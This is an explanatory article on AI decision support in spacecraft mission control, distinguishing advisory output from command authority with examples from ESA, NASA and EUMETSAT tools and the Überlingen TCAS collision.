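# AI decision support in spacecraft operations and the separation of advice from command authority

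## How are spacecraft commanded, and who may command them?

Spacecraft operations is the work of monitoring a spacecraft's condition after launch, planning what it does next and sending it instructions. People on the ground do most of this work, even when astronauts are aboard, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to search manuals, summarise data, forecast faults and draft plans. Software in this role is an advisory system, which means its output informs a person's decision and has no approved path of its own to the spacecraft. Command authority is the recognised right to decide that a command goes to a spacecraft or runs on board. Whether advice and authority stay separate in practice depends a good deal on how commanding works.

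Telemetry is the data a spacecraft sends down about its state, such as temperatures, voltages and switch positions. A telecommand is an instruction that the ground sends up for execution on board, and the sending is the uplink. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), the European standard on what makes an uncrewed spacecraft operable from the ground, defines both terms in much the same way, though it counts scientific data as telemetry too. (ECSS is the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations write common standards.)

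### One command from start to finish

Suppose an orbiter's telemetry shows a part running warm, and turning the solar arrays slightly away from the Sun would cool it. The flight control team, which monitors and commands the spacecraft, must first judge whether the reading is true. NASA's account of an ammonia alarm on the International Space Station (ISS) describes such a check. The crew sampled the cabin air in the Russian segment and found no ammonia, the controllers found no other signs of a leak in their data, and a computer problem began to look like the better explanation. ECSS asks designers for at least two independent measurements of the state of every mission-critical function, which a team can compare.

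Most spacecraft follow plans that operators wrote days, weeks or months earlier, as Frank (2019) explains in *Artificial Intelligence*. Separate groups often write the plans for separate subsystems. On the ISS, one team plans where the solar arrays point and another plans the astronauts' day, and the two plans have to be compatible before either can run. If the warm orbiter's arrays face away from the Sun, they produce less power, so an instrument may have to stay off for a while.

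The team then selects commands from the mission's command dictionary, which lists every command the spacecraft accepts and the values each one may take. It usually follows a procedure that others have already approved. ECSS requires each telecommand to carry one function and to keep the same meaning for the whole mission. This rules out a toggle, such as a command that turns a heater on if it is off and off if it is on, because the sender would need to know the heater's current state to predict the command's effect. Critical commands, which could cause the loss of crew, vehicle or mission if sent wrongly, usually require two separate actions.

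Engineers can test the commands on a simulator or a digital twin, a software replica of the spacecraft. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), describes JPL engineers doing this for two rover drives in December 2025. An authorized person approves the commands, and a ground station sends them.

The command cycle ends with confirmation. ECSS requires that the ground be able to verify that the spacecraft accepted each telecommand, routed it correctly and executed it, and that the effect show in telemetry. The spacecraft rejects a command with the wrong length or a bad checksum at acceptance, but a mistaken command that is well formed will often pass. ECSS asks for some onboard protection, for instance against forbidden mode changes, but flight software has no general way to compare a command with what its sender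 meant.

### Who decides

eCFR's *Space Flight*, the part of the online US federal code that covers NASA crews, makes the flight director responsible for directing the ISS mission and puts a flight director in charge of real-time operations at all times. The ISS commander, the highest authority among the astronauts on board, works under the flight director's direction. Commanders may change the crew's routine on their own authority to deal with contingencies, do urgent work for the safety of the crew or station, or conduct critical flight operations. On NASA's other crewed missions, excluding commercially licensed flights, the commander has more discretion, with "absolute authority" to take whatever action safety requires, but still answers to the flight director in normal flight.

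Specialists work under the flight director, each at a console for one or more systems, such as power and heat, life support, flight computers, trajectory, or robotics. They send most of the commands. A NASA flight director, Rarick, in *ISS Operations & Planning for Human Spaceflight*, put the total in 2013 at about 3,000 a day, or roughly one every half minute. The flight director can hardly consider each one. Controllers run approved procedures on a common timeline, and only the flight director can approve a departure from that timeline. "A person approved the command" can therefore mean anything from a long discussion in the control room to one controller working through a list that others approved a year earlier.

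Control centres in Moscow, Munich and Tsukuba, Japan, each look after their own modules of the International Space Station. NASA's *The International Space Station* (2018), a book by flight directors, describes each partner's team as responsible for its own systems, and NASA as responsible for integration and all safety aspects of the station. When the centres confer on the shared voice loop, the flight director in Houston has the final word, according to Rarick.

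Uncrewed missions have smaller teams. At the European Space Agency, a spacecraft operations manager leads each team. Elsewhere, a contractor may do the daily commanding, as Lockheed Martin's engineers in Denver did for NASA's Mars Global Surveyor.

### Decisions made before flight

A flight rule is a decision, agreed before flight, about what the team will do in a given situation. According to NASA's report on Apollo flight control, flight rules were needed because in some situations there was "no time to review possible actions - only time to respond". They differ from procedures, which list specific steps. In Rarick's examples, a procedure contains the commands that order an approaching vehicle to abort, while a flight rule sets how far cabin pressure may fall in a leak before the crew evacuates.

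NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2007) covers a single shuttle mission and the station stage that followed it. Its rules include the conditions for going ahead with a rendezvous, manoeuvres to avoid debris, the choice of landing site and the grounds for ending the mission early. They take precedence over the general rule books where the two conflict. The European Space Agency used similar rules for its ATV cargo ship. ESA's *Flight rules* describes them as the flight director's primary guidelines, only a few of which required anything of the astronauts.

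Engineers, other flight controllers, the astronaut office and programme managers sign off NASA's rules, as do foreign partners when a rule concerns them. Teams then rehearse in simulations to find gaps in the rules. The first typical finding Rarick lists is a realistic failure that no rule covers. A controller may depart from a rule with a sufficient rationale, a risk analysis and the flight director's approval.

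### What runs on board without a person

Spacecraft routinely execute commands with nobody watching. The simplest means is the on-board schedule, a list of telecommands that the ground loads in advance, each with a release time. ECSS counts the ground as the source of a command released this way, which seems right because a person chose both the command and its release time. The ground can also load on-board control procedures, which are small programs that can read telemetry and act on it. ECSS grades missions from E1 to E4. At E1, people control the spacecraft mainly in real time. E2 missions use stored schedules, E3 missions use event-driven operations, and at E4 an on-board planner reworks the plan to meet its goals.

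ECSS requires that on-board control procedures be able to send any command the ground could send. The ground limits them by choosing what to load, and it must also be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually.

Faults often need a quicker reaction than people can give. Failure detection, isolation and recovery software compares readings with limits, cuts off a failed unit and, where it can, switches to a spare. ECSS calls for this software to be layered. Each layer handles the faults it can and passes the rest up to the next, with the ground as the top layer. The software must also not react to a single sample, because one bad value could then trigger the reconfiguration of a healthy spacecraft.

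When a fault affects a function that the whole spacecraft depends on, the spacecraft enters safe mode, a protected state it can maintain by itself. ECSS's definition requires that it can stay there, with communications open, for much longer than ground operators need to react. A more basic survival mode is for cases where the spacecraft cannot achieve or maintain safe mode. Software triggers safe mode automatically, but recovery must take place under ground control, so a person has to restart the mission.

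### What distance changes

How much a mission relies on its own software depends largely on its distance from Earth. A radio signal reaches the ISS in a fraction of a second, so controllers in Houston can fly the station from the ground, which leaves the astronauts free for science. A signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, a delay that makes conversation awkward but is workable for commanding. At Mars's average distance of 225 million kilometres, a signal takes about twelve and a half minutes. During Perseverance's drives in December 2025, when Mars was nearly on the far side of the Sun, it took about twenty. A driver on Earth would have seen the rover slip about twenty minutes after it happened, and a command to stop would have taken another twenty minutes to arrive.

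Human drivers plan a Mars rover's route in advance instead of steering it live. According to JPL, they have done this for 28 years by studying images and status data, sketching a route as waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sending the plan to the rover to execute. The Sun sometimes interrupts communication by coming between Earth and Mars. ECSS recommends that a deep-space craft be able to stay in safe mode for the longest such interruption plus ten days.

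Delay also makes the work harder for people. Frank describes simulations in a mock deep-space habitat, where crews and flight controllers worked through normal activities, system failures and medical emergencies with delays of up to 5 seconds (the Moon), 50 seconds (a near-Earth asteroid) and 300 seconds (Mars). Mental workload generally rose with the delay for both crew and controllers. AI tools for planning and fault management, together with better displays and communication protocols, reduced it. The 300-second delay is less than half the delay to Mars at its average distance, so a real crew might well find the work harder than these volunteers did.

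### How one wrong address cost a spacecraft

The solar array adjustment imagined earlier resembles the last command that Mars Global Surveyor is known to have carried out. NASA lost the orbiter in November 2006, after ten years of operation. *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of a NASA internal review board, traces the probable cause to a cleanup task.

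In September 2005 the operations team updated the angle at which the main antenna would point in contingency mode, the orbiter's equivalent of safe mode. The team entered the angle in two redundant control systems at different times and with slightly different precision. The difference did not matter numerically, but a later memory readout revealed it, and the team set out to correct it. In June 2006 the team sent the correction to the wrong memory address. The upload disabled the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn and corrupted the antenna angle.

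Nobody noticed for five months. On 2 November, the team commanded a routine move of the arrays to control temperature, and one array drove against its hard stop. The fault protection software registered a jammed array and put the orbiter into contingency mode, in an orientation that left one battery in direct sunlight. The battery overheated, the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it, and the other battery could not carry the load alone. Both batteries were probably flat within twelve hours. The controllers could not see any of this because the antenna was by then pointing away from Earth. The last telemetry they received had shown many alarms but no immediate danger.

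The board found that the team had followed its procedures, and that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* mentions one remedy under consideration, a more thorough review of all non-routine changes to stored data before upload. One requirement in the 2025 ECSS standard bears directly on the original error. Operators must change parameters through dedicated telecommands, not through general-purpose writes to memory, where a wrong address silently alters something else. The standard also requires that no telecommand lead to the loss of the mission if executed at the wrong time or in the wrong configuration. The loss of Mars Global Surveyor suggests that this is hard to guarantee, since it took two commands, five months apart, and the second was ordinary. If an AI system had drafted the June correction with the same wrong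 address, the team's procedures would presumably have missed the error too.

### The kinds of AI involved

Different kinds of AI support different parts of the command cycle. Anomaly detectors flag telemetry that departs from its normal pattern. Other diagnostic tools use an explicit model of the spacecraft. Frank describes one that covered about 3,500 ways the Orion capsule could fail, and NASA tested it on data from the capsule's first test flight. Forecasting tools estimate how a reading or a component will change, for example when a battery will no longer hold enough charge. Planning tools search for a schedule that meets the mission's goals within its limits on power, time and equipment. Frank's team built a planning tool for a simulated habitat, and it reran every five minutes or whenever a fault occurred.

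Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can answer questions about manuals and draft procedures or reports. Some can also interpret images. JPL used models of this kind from the AI company Anthropic to choose the waypoints for the December 2025 drives.

Frank also describes plan executives, programs that carry out a plan. On the ISS, an operator started one with a single action to power up an experiment rack. The program then commanded the power-up itself, sending 59 commands and monitoring 236 items of data, work previously done by three flight controllers.

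## Where does advice end and command begin?

When an operator on the ISS starts the program that powers up an experiment rack, one human action leads to 59 commands. The operator chose the goal and the moment, so most people would say the operator was in command. This is less clear if another program had recommended the power-up and the operator agreed because there was no time to look into it.

Regulations, flight rules and job descriptions assign command authority. Effective authority is the power to determine what happens in practice, whoever holds the formal right. An advisory system has no command authority, but it can have substantial effective authority. If nobody decided to give it that authority, the authority is covert. Software has delegated authority when an organisation openly gives it command authority for stated actions, within stated limits, and can take it back.

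### Scales of automation

The best-known attempt to draw the line comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. Engineers at the time tended to speak of a system as either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels, and the version in common use runs roughly as follows:

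1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
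9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer acts and ignores the person.

Software at levels 2 to 4 only produces options, so it is formally advisory. From level 6 upwards it can act without anyone's approval. Level 5 is harder to classify. It counts as advice only if approval is a separate, authorised act that releases a proposed command for sending, and only if the software cannot perform that act itself. The difference between levels 5 and 6 is clearest when the person is asleep or busy at another console, because the software then does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6.

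A single number is a poor measure of how automated a job is, because a computer can do most of one part and none of another. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The program that powers up the experiment rack would rate high on carrying out and low on choosing. An anomaly detector that monitors thousands of telemetry readings would rate high on gathering and analysing, and at the bottom of the scale on choosing and carrying out.

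These ratings measure how much of each function the computer performs, which can differ from how much influence it has. If a fault detector misses a fault, the flight control team will carry on as if the spacecraft were healthy, even though the detector selected no action and sent no command.

### Autonomy and authority

Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, separated autonomy from authority, a distinction that the ten levels blur. Olson and Wuennenberg's *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* applies his framework to drones. Autonomy is the ability to act without human input, and authority is the ability to make control inputs that the human operator cannot override. Authority in this sense is a technical property of the control system, unlike command authority, which is a right.

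As automation increases, a system's ability to act unattended and its power to overrule people usually increase together, but a system can have one without much of the other. A satellite's on-board schedule releases commands with nobody watching, but the ground can cancel them beforehand. The hard limits in some airliners' flight computers are nearly the opposite, since they take effect when the pilot moves the controls, and the pilot cannot push the aircraft past them.

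Distance from Earth can give a spacecraft's autonomous software authority in practice. ECSS requires that the ground be able to switch off autonomous functions, including every on-board fault response except passive hardware such as fuses. In normal modes, a function that the ground has disabled must stay off until the ground enables it again. But when the spacecraft is at Mars, most fault responses will have finished before anyone on Earth hears of the fault, so the ground can overrule the software only in advance.

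### What the spacecraft scale leaves out

In their October 2025 wording, the ECSS levels for carrying out a normal mission are:

| Level | ECSS's description | What the spacecraft can do |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | "Mission execution under ground control; limited on-board capability for safety issues" | Obey real-time commands and hold a few stored ones for safety |
| E2 | "Execution of pre-planned, ground-defined, mission operations on-board" | Run a stored schedule |
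| E3 | "Execution of adaptive mission operations on-board" | Respond to events and run control procedures |
| E4 | "Execution of goal-oriented mission operations on-board" | Rework its plan to meet goals |

Levels E1 to E4 cover only on-board functions, so they don't describe how ground teams make decisions. A satellite could be at E1, the least automated level, even if an AI on the ground generated its every command and a controller approved each one within two seconds. Software would then determine almost everything the satellite did. The people who set goals for an E4 spacecraft, meanwhile, might use no AI at all.

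The standard leaves a similar gap when it defines authorization as the right of an authenticated entity to perform a function, because it does not require the entity to be a person. A spacecraft can check that a command comes from a recognised source, but not whether anyone there thought about it.

### One burn, five kinds of help

Suppose a tracking service warns a satellite operator that a piece of debris will pass dangerously close in thirty hours. A small burn, or firing of the thrusters, would widen the gap but use up some propellant and observing time. The spacecraft operations manager has command authority over the burn. An AI system could help in five ways, each closer to command than the one before.

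An AI system might only summarise a collision warning. The manager keeps both formal and effective authority as long as somebody reads the warning itself. If nobody does so on a busy shift, a bad summary can determine the decision. For example, if the summary gives the predicted miss distance but omits that the tracking data are poor, the manager may well decide against a burn, and that decision produces no command for anyone to review.

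If the AI simulates possible burns, the manager keeps the formal right to choose but shares effective authority with the AI, or with whoever set up the simulations. For example, if all five simulated burns raise the orbit, the manager has a real choice among them but sees no option that lowers it. The manager therefore needs to be able to request cases the AI did not offer.

Once the AI recommends a particular burn, the manager's effective authority depends largely on how much time remains before the close approach. With thirty hours left, the team can do its own calculation, look for better tracking data and reject the recommendation if it looks wrong, so the manager keeps both formal and effective authority. If the warning arrives forty minutes before the close approach and the team has no second calculation, the manager can do little except agree. The manager still has formal authority,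 but effective authority has probably passed to the AI. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without looking for contrary evidence or despite having it, may have the same effect even when there is plenty of time.

The AI might go further and draft the command. The manager, or a controller acting for the manager, still has formal authority because one of them must release it. But the draft already sets the burn's start time, direction and duration, and the approver may not work these out again. An approver who doesn't decides whether to burn but leaves the choice of burn largely to the AI. Billings called this kind of arrangement management by consent. Olson and Wuennenberg point out that designers must give the operator enough information and time for the consent to be informed, and they cite research suggesting that this is difficult under time pressure.

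Finally, the AI might send the command unless the manager vetoes it. It can then command the spacecraft without the manager acting, so it is no longer an advisory system, even if the operator calls it one. If the organisation openly approved this arrangement and set limits, the software has delegated authority over the burn and the manager has a right of veto. If an engineer set it up for convenience without authorised approval, the manager alone retains formal authority. Either way, the software has effective authority whenever the manager is absent, busy or unsure.

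Billings uses the term "management by exception" for automation that acts unless a person steps in. Olson and Wuennenberg warn that it may demand even more of the operator than giving consent does, because the operator must recognise what the system is doing and why, and have a means of stopping it. Their drone operator can also intervene after an avoidance manoeuvre has begun. But a satellite operator who stops a burn halfway has already used propellant and may have put the satellite on a worse path.

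### A three-part test

The burn example suggests three questions to ask about any system called advisory. They combine ideas from the models above, and no published standard sets them out in this form.

If the software's output can reach the spacecraft without a separate authorised act, the software is commanding. This applies to indirect routes too, such as a folder whose contents another program uplinks automatically, or an approval button that the AI can press through its access to the control-room software.

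Whether an AI's recommendation is still advice depends partly on whether the person receiving it can judge it in the time available. The person also needs the skill to spot a bad recommendation and some information that did not come from the AI. A controller who checks a proposed burn against a plot that the same AI drew has done little to verify the burn.

Whether an AI's recommendation is advice depends partly on whether controllers can realistically refuse it. The rules may allow refusal while everyday practice discourages it, for example if controllers must justify every rejection in writing but never an acceptance. Controllers also need an alternative plan. If they reject the only plan an hour before a close approach, they may in effect be choosing the collision risk.

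A system is advisory in substance if its output cannot take effect without a person's approval and people are able to judge and refuse it. If approval is required but people cannot judge the output or cannot refuse it, the system has effective authority through the people who approve its suggestions. That may still be the best arrangement. Airliners carry a system of this kind, and its history is a good reason not to rely much on the word "advisory".

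### The advice that pilots must follow

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when each will be closest. Above 20,000 feet, it issues an alert called a traffic advisory 48 seconds before that moment, and a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", 35 seconds before. If both aircraft carry the system, their computers coordinate so that the two crews receive opposite instructions. European Union law defines a resolution advisory as an indication "recommending a manoeuvre", or a restriction on manoeuvres, to keep aircraft apart (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025).

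On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, a controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a "climb" advisory to the Tupolev and a "descend" advisory to the Boeing, whose captain descended.

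In the Tupolev, the copilot objected that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The crew kept descending. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The FAA account concludes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. BFU found that the controller's instruction, though late, would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The crews had been taught opposite priorities. The Tupolev's flight manual described air traffic control's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, while the Boeing's operator trained its pilots to follow TCAS.

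The international rules left the question open. They gave pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict, which BFU considered incompatible with how TCAS works. BFU also objected to the term "recommendation" in the German air traffic regulations. It agreed in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but said the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". In terms of the three-part test, the crew could not judge the advice in the time available.

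The accident had other causes. The controller was alone, working at two screens, and maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system. But the same confusion over whom to obey had arisen before. In January 2001, a Japan Air Lines 747 descended on a controller's instruction against a TCAS advisory to climb, while a DC-10 from the same airline descended on its own TCAS advisory. The crews avoided a collision at the last moment, and the 747's abrupt dive seriously injured nine people.

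In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow resolution advisories whatever air traffic control tells them. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, adopted stronger procedures in March 2003, effective that November. The current European rule, which the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* reproduces for Britain, requires pilots to follow an advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, later warned that some manuals could be read as letting crews disregard an advisory because of what they could see outside, and reminded crews that the rule also applies in clear weather.

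The pilot is still formally in charge, and TCAS's output is legally an advisory. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, nothing relieves the pilot-in-command of responsibility for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. In practice, TCAS has nearly all the authority for those last 35 seconds. It was given that authority by a public decision with a stated exception, so the arrangement is close to delegation, although a pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre.

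TCAS is a weak precedent for obeying AI advisers in general. It performs one narrow task, in seconds, from measured positions, and its advice works best if both crews obey. An AI that recommends a burn thirty hours ahead lacks most of these features, and a team with thirty hours can find a better basis for its decision than the AI's recommendation. Even TCAS allows for imperfect obedience. In 2008 its designers revised the software so that it could reverse its advice in more situations, including some in which one crew flies the wrong way.

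### Levels for tasks, not systems

Some researchers who study operators at work doubt that level scales are much use. In an exchange with Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The models' predictions often don't match what happens in real settings. Jamieson and Skraaning want research to move from artificial tasks towards the problems that designers of real operating environments face.

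A related objection is that assigning one level to a whole system is misleading, because authority shifts with the task and the moment. Olson and Wuennenberg note that a drone may report its position automatically while its operator avoids collisions by hand, because the alarms are not reliable enough. A mission-control assistant might look up a valve number and, an hour later, recommend a burn. Someone told only that it is "a level 4 system" would learn little about its role in either task.

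The usual answer is to rate individual tasks instead of whole systems. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) uses this approach because designers automate specific tasks, and a phrase like "autonomous aircraft" is too broad to set requirements by. Even navigation may need to be broken into smaller tasks first. The framework separates automation that controls the flight, such as an autopilot, from automation that calculates and presents information, such as a fuel estimate. It then classifies automation by whether it can perform the task, whether the pilot must supervise it and whether the pilot can perform the task instead. The pilot watches "supervised" automation and can take over from it, but has no means of doing a task handled by "autonomous" automation.

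An operator should likewise apply the three-part test to one kind of output and one decision, assuming the shortest notice at which that decision might arise. The burn recommendation passes with thirty hours' notice and probably fails with forty minutes. A team could write a flight rule that treats the AI's recommendation as advice when there is more than a certain amount of notice, and calls for a response agreed in advance when there is less.

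This deals with the objection that authority shifts, but only partly with Jamieson and Skraaning's point about prediction. A team can establish from its procedures that a controller is allowed to refuse a recommendation and has twenty minutes to consider it. But the team would have to watch controllers at work to find out whether they do refuse bad recommendations.

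## What do advisory AI systems do in mission control today?

Flight control teams mostly use AI to find information, monitor telemetry and investigate faults. Some newer systems can operate mission control software, and at least one can send commands, but their developers have tried them only on simulators and test systems. Most of the public evidence comes from the developers' own papers, which give more detail on how the systems work than on how often they are wrong.

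### Searching a mission's records

A controller who sees an unfamiliar alarm may need the procedure for the affected unit, the report from the last time it happened and the telemetry from that day. These are often stored in separate systems. OCAI (Operations CompAnIon), which ESA developed at ESOC, its control centre in Darmstadt, Germany, searches them together. *Bridging ESA Innovations with Commercial Space Operations* (Madhogaria, Nidugala and colleagues, 2025) reports that OCAI reads telemetry and telecommand archives, procedures, anomaly reports, manuals, and both human and machine logs.

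OCAI can search by keyword, which works well for something like a document number. It can also search by meaning. It converts each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and looks for documents whose embeddings are close to the query's. A combined method finds candidates by keyword and ranks them using embeddings. OCAI also uses a knowledge graph, a map of how commands, telemetry parameters, procedures and events are related, to add related terms to a search.

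The number of missions using OCAI has grown. An early version of ESA's web page about AI in operations counted six. A later version, *A²I Roadmap*, gives ten, and Madhogaria and colleagues put the figure at 14 in May 2025. *Artificial Intelligence for mission operations automation roadmap* (De Canio, Ntagiou and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of ESOC's missions have adopted it. Controllers evidently find OCAI useful, but adoption figures don't measure how often a search misses the document that matters. If OCAI fails to find the report of an earlier fault, the team may treat a known problem as a new one without anyone noticing the omission.

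OCAI's links to other systems retrieve information, so a controller who acts on a search result still has to prepare any command outside OCAI. Controllers may soon be able to do both in the same software, because Telespazio Germany, which supplies mission control systems, has been building OCAI into EASE-Rise, its commercial platform for monitoring, planning and controlling satellites. Telespazio Germany (2026) announced in May that it had fully integrated another AI product, AIKO's gifted_GENE, into the platform so that operators could use AI without leaving their usual workflow. This is convenient, but it increases the need to know which of the platform's functions the AI can access.

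### How a language model answers from documents

OCAI began as a search engine, and in 2025 its developers were adding written answers through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. Without those passages, the model would answer from its training data, which are unlikely to include a particular satellite's manuals.

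Mofie, an experimental assistant at EUMETSAT, the organisation that operates Europe's weather satellites, shows how the method works. Some EUMETSAT programmes will run for more than 20 years, and engineers who understand the old workarounds leave in the meantime. Vicente, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Maintenance lifecycle of mission control applications*, built Mofie to answer questions about the control software from its documentation:

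1. A program collects requirements, manuals and anomaly reports, and removes tables, images and contents pages. A language model then summarises what is left.
2. The program splits the summaries into chunks and stores an embedding of each one in a database.
3. When an engineer submits a question, Mofie turns it into an embedding and retrieves the ten closest chunks from each collection of documents.
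4. A language model writes an answer from the question, the retrieved chunks and its own training.

Errors can enter at each step. Stripping the tables from a manual may remove the numerical limits an engineer needs. The search may retrieve the wrong passages, or the model may combine the right passages badly.

Vicente and colleagues published four examples of Mofie's answers. Two were good. In one of these, Mofie was asked whether several people could use a planning system at once, and it correctly replied that the system was not designed for this but could run some activities in parallel. Another question involved two systems, and Mofie gave a procedure for the wrong one, though its answer still helped the user find the information. In the remaining example, Mofie invented results that were not in its documents. Four examples are far too few to give an error rate. The wrong procedure is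 perhaps the most interesting case, because the answer presumably helped only a user who knew enough to work around the mistake. A newcomer might have followed the procedure, but Mofie could not have carried it out itself because it can only write answers.

Astronauts far from Earth could use something similar, because they could not wait for people on the ground to look things up. *Towards a Reliable Offline Personal AI Assistant for Long Duration Spaceflight* (Bensch, 2024) proposed an assistant that would run without a connection to Earth and combine AI with knowledge graphs and augmented reality, which overlays information on what the astronaut sees. The assistant was meant to let crews work more autonomously, which would also leave fewer people to check its answers.

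### Monitoring telemetry

A spacecraft usually sends down a few thousand telemetry parameters, too many for engineers to examine by hand. The usual software raises an alarm when a parameter crosses a fixed limit. ESA's 4caster instead predicts how parameters will behave in the near future and can report when the actual readings differ from its predictions. This might reveal a problem before any parameter crosses its limit.

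*Artificial Intelligence-based short-term satellite health forecasting* (De Canio, Krstova et al., 2024) explains that few missions adopted ESOC's earlier forecasting tools. Engineers had to label periods of normal behaviour by hand, and frequent false alarms added to their work. 4caster processes several hundred parameters together with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its developers built it around CryoSat-2, an ESA satellite that measures polar ice. ESA lists 4caster as developed for one mission and has yet to finalise the plan for using it in operations.

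*Beyond Earthbound Benchmarks* tested four general-purpose forecasting models, not including 4caster, on ESA telemetry they had not been trained on. Most did better than a simple forecast that repeats the previous cycle. When the data were sampled less often, the models became better at estimating the range of likely values but significantly worse at predicting the value itself. A team using such forecasts would therefore want to see the range as well as the predicted value.

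SMAI, another telemetry tool, relies more on what controllers already know. It comes from AISHGO, an ESA-funded project to bring AI into satellite monitoring and ground operations, described in *Innovating Space Operations with AI* (Policella, Martinez and colleagues, 2025). A controller defines a "signature", a combination of events, telecommands and telemetry that marks a known behaviour. For example, a signature might match whenever an onboard unit reconfigures itself without a telecommand from the ground to do so. SMAI looks for the signature in new data and emails the controller when it finds a match. Its AI lets controllers specify a pattern by giving examples, and suggests other parameters that may be connected.

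SMAI reads the history of telecommands but sends only notifications. Controllers can fairly easily verify a match to a definition they wrote. 4caster can flag things nobody thought to define, but controllers may find it harder to work out why the forecast and the reading disagree. In May 2025, ESOC and the German Space Operations Center were running SMAI as a beta product inside the data viewers their controllers already used.

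AISHGO's developers also built a tool to predict trouble with the atomic clocks at ESA's ground stations. They tried it on about five years of data from the stations at Cebreros in Spain and Malargüe in Argentina. It detected several real problems, on average about a week in advance, including one that the clock team had missed at the time. This is encouraging, but the developers had used the same records to design the tool, so they knew what it ought to find. The project plans a better test of its accuracy in shadow mode, where the tool makes predictions that nobody acts on.

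### Finding the cause of a fault

When something goes wrong on a spacecraft, the flight control team searches for similar cases, relevant documents and unusual telemetry. ESA has a language-model assistant that gathers and consolidates this material, work that teams previously did by hand. ESA lists it as operational on two missions. The team still decides what caused the fault, but the assistant influences which explanations the team considers.

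AISHGO produced a comparable tool, AIIA, for engineers who look after ground stations. AIIA suggests a category of cause for each new incident and shows similar past incidents. One of its two methods picks the most common category among the most similar incidents, so it would tend to repeat any misdiagnosis that is common in the records. Engineers insisted on seeing the similar incidents so that they could check their conclusions against them.

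AIIA also includes Engi, a chat assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation to draw on incident logs, anomaly reports, station journals, emails and chat messages. A separate model checks whether the retrieved text supports each answer. This should catch some invented answers, but not errors in the retrieved text. Engi also takes in the messages that engineers exchange during an investigation. This keeps it up to date, but it could also repeat one engineer's early guess to a colleague as if it were evidence. In May 2025, the developers were still trying to reduce invented answers, while engineers at both control centres were testing the assistant.

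The most detailed test results come from China. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes SpaceHMchat, a chat assistant for operators with thousands of satellites, who cannot give each one a team of senior experts. For a satellite's power system, the assistant identifies the operating mode, such as charging in sunlight, runs software that detects anomalies, names the likely fault and suggests repairs. The researchers built a ground replica of a power system, with 33 sensors, and deliberately introduced 17 types of fault.

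In 50 randomly chosen tasks, SpaceHMchat identified the operating mode correctly every time and made no errors in 350 steps of reasoning. However, it only had to follow a decision tree that engineers had written in advance, with steps such as checking whether the solar panel voltage was above 1 volt. SpaceHMchat also ran the anomaly detection software successfully on the first attempt in 49 of the 50 tasks. This result measures its ability to run the software, but whether the software finds the anomalies depends on the algorithm that the user chooses.

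Naming the fault was harder. SpaceHMchat named it correctly in 89.4% of more than 85,000 samples, choosing from a list of known faults. A real satellite can fail in a way that is not on the list, and the model might then name the nearest match and give a plausible reason for it.

SpaceHMchat suggests repairs by searching its documents, which took a little over two minutes. The researchers estimate that experts would need more than half an hour. The researchers judged all 50 answers helpful and could trace 939 of the 965 citations to a document. They say the model lost the other 26 references while writing, but that the content was in the knowledge base. An engineer would still be unable to check those 26 quickly.

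Di and colleagues want junior staff to handle routine faults with SpaceHMchat and call in senior experts for difficult ones, which would save the experts a lot of time. But a wrong diagnosis may look routine, and junior staff are probably the least able to spot it. The researchers describe SpaceHMchat as a copilot and leave control with people, although they expect that later systems could issue repair commands themselves.

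### Agents that operate control software

ESOC wants to be able to operate twice as many missions by 2030. De Canio and colleagues report that AI has already cut the time planners of ESOC's XMM-Newton space telescope spend on repetitive tasks by a factor of three to seven. They also list automatic execution of control actions among the aims of the centre's AI programme. This would require software that does more than search and warn.

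Besides Mofie, EUMETSAT's engineers built three experimental agents, Fiona, Alex and Sara. An agent here is a language model that can use other software. Feiteirinha, Vicente and Palladino (2025) write in *A Scalable Architecture for Integrating AI and Non-AI Agents in Space Mission* that they began with the maintenance of control software because maintenance engineers work with simulators and test environments, where an agent can make mistakes without endangering a satellite.

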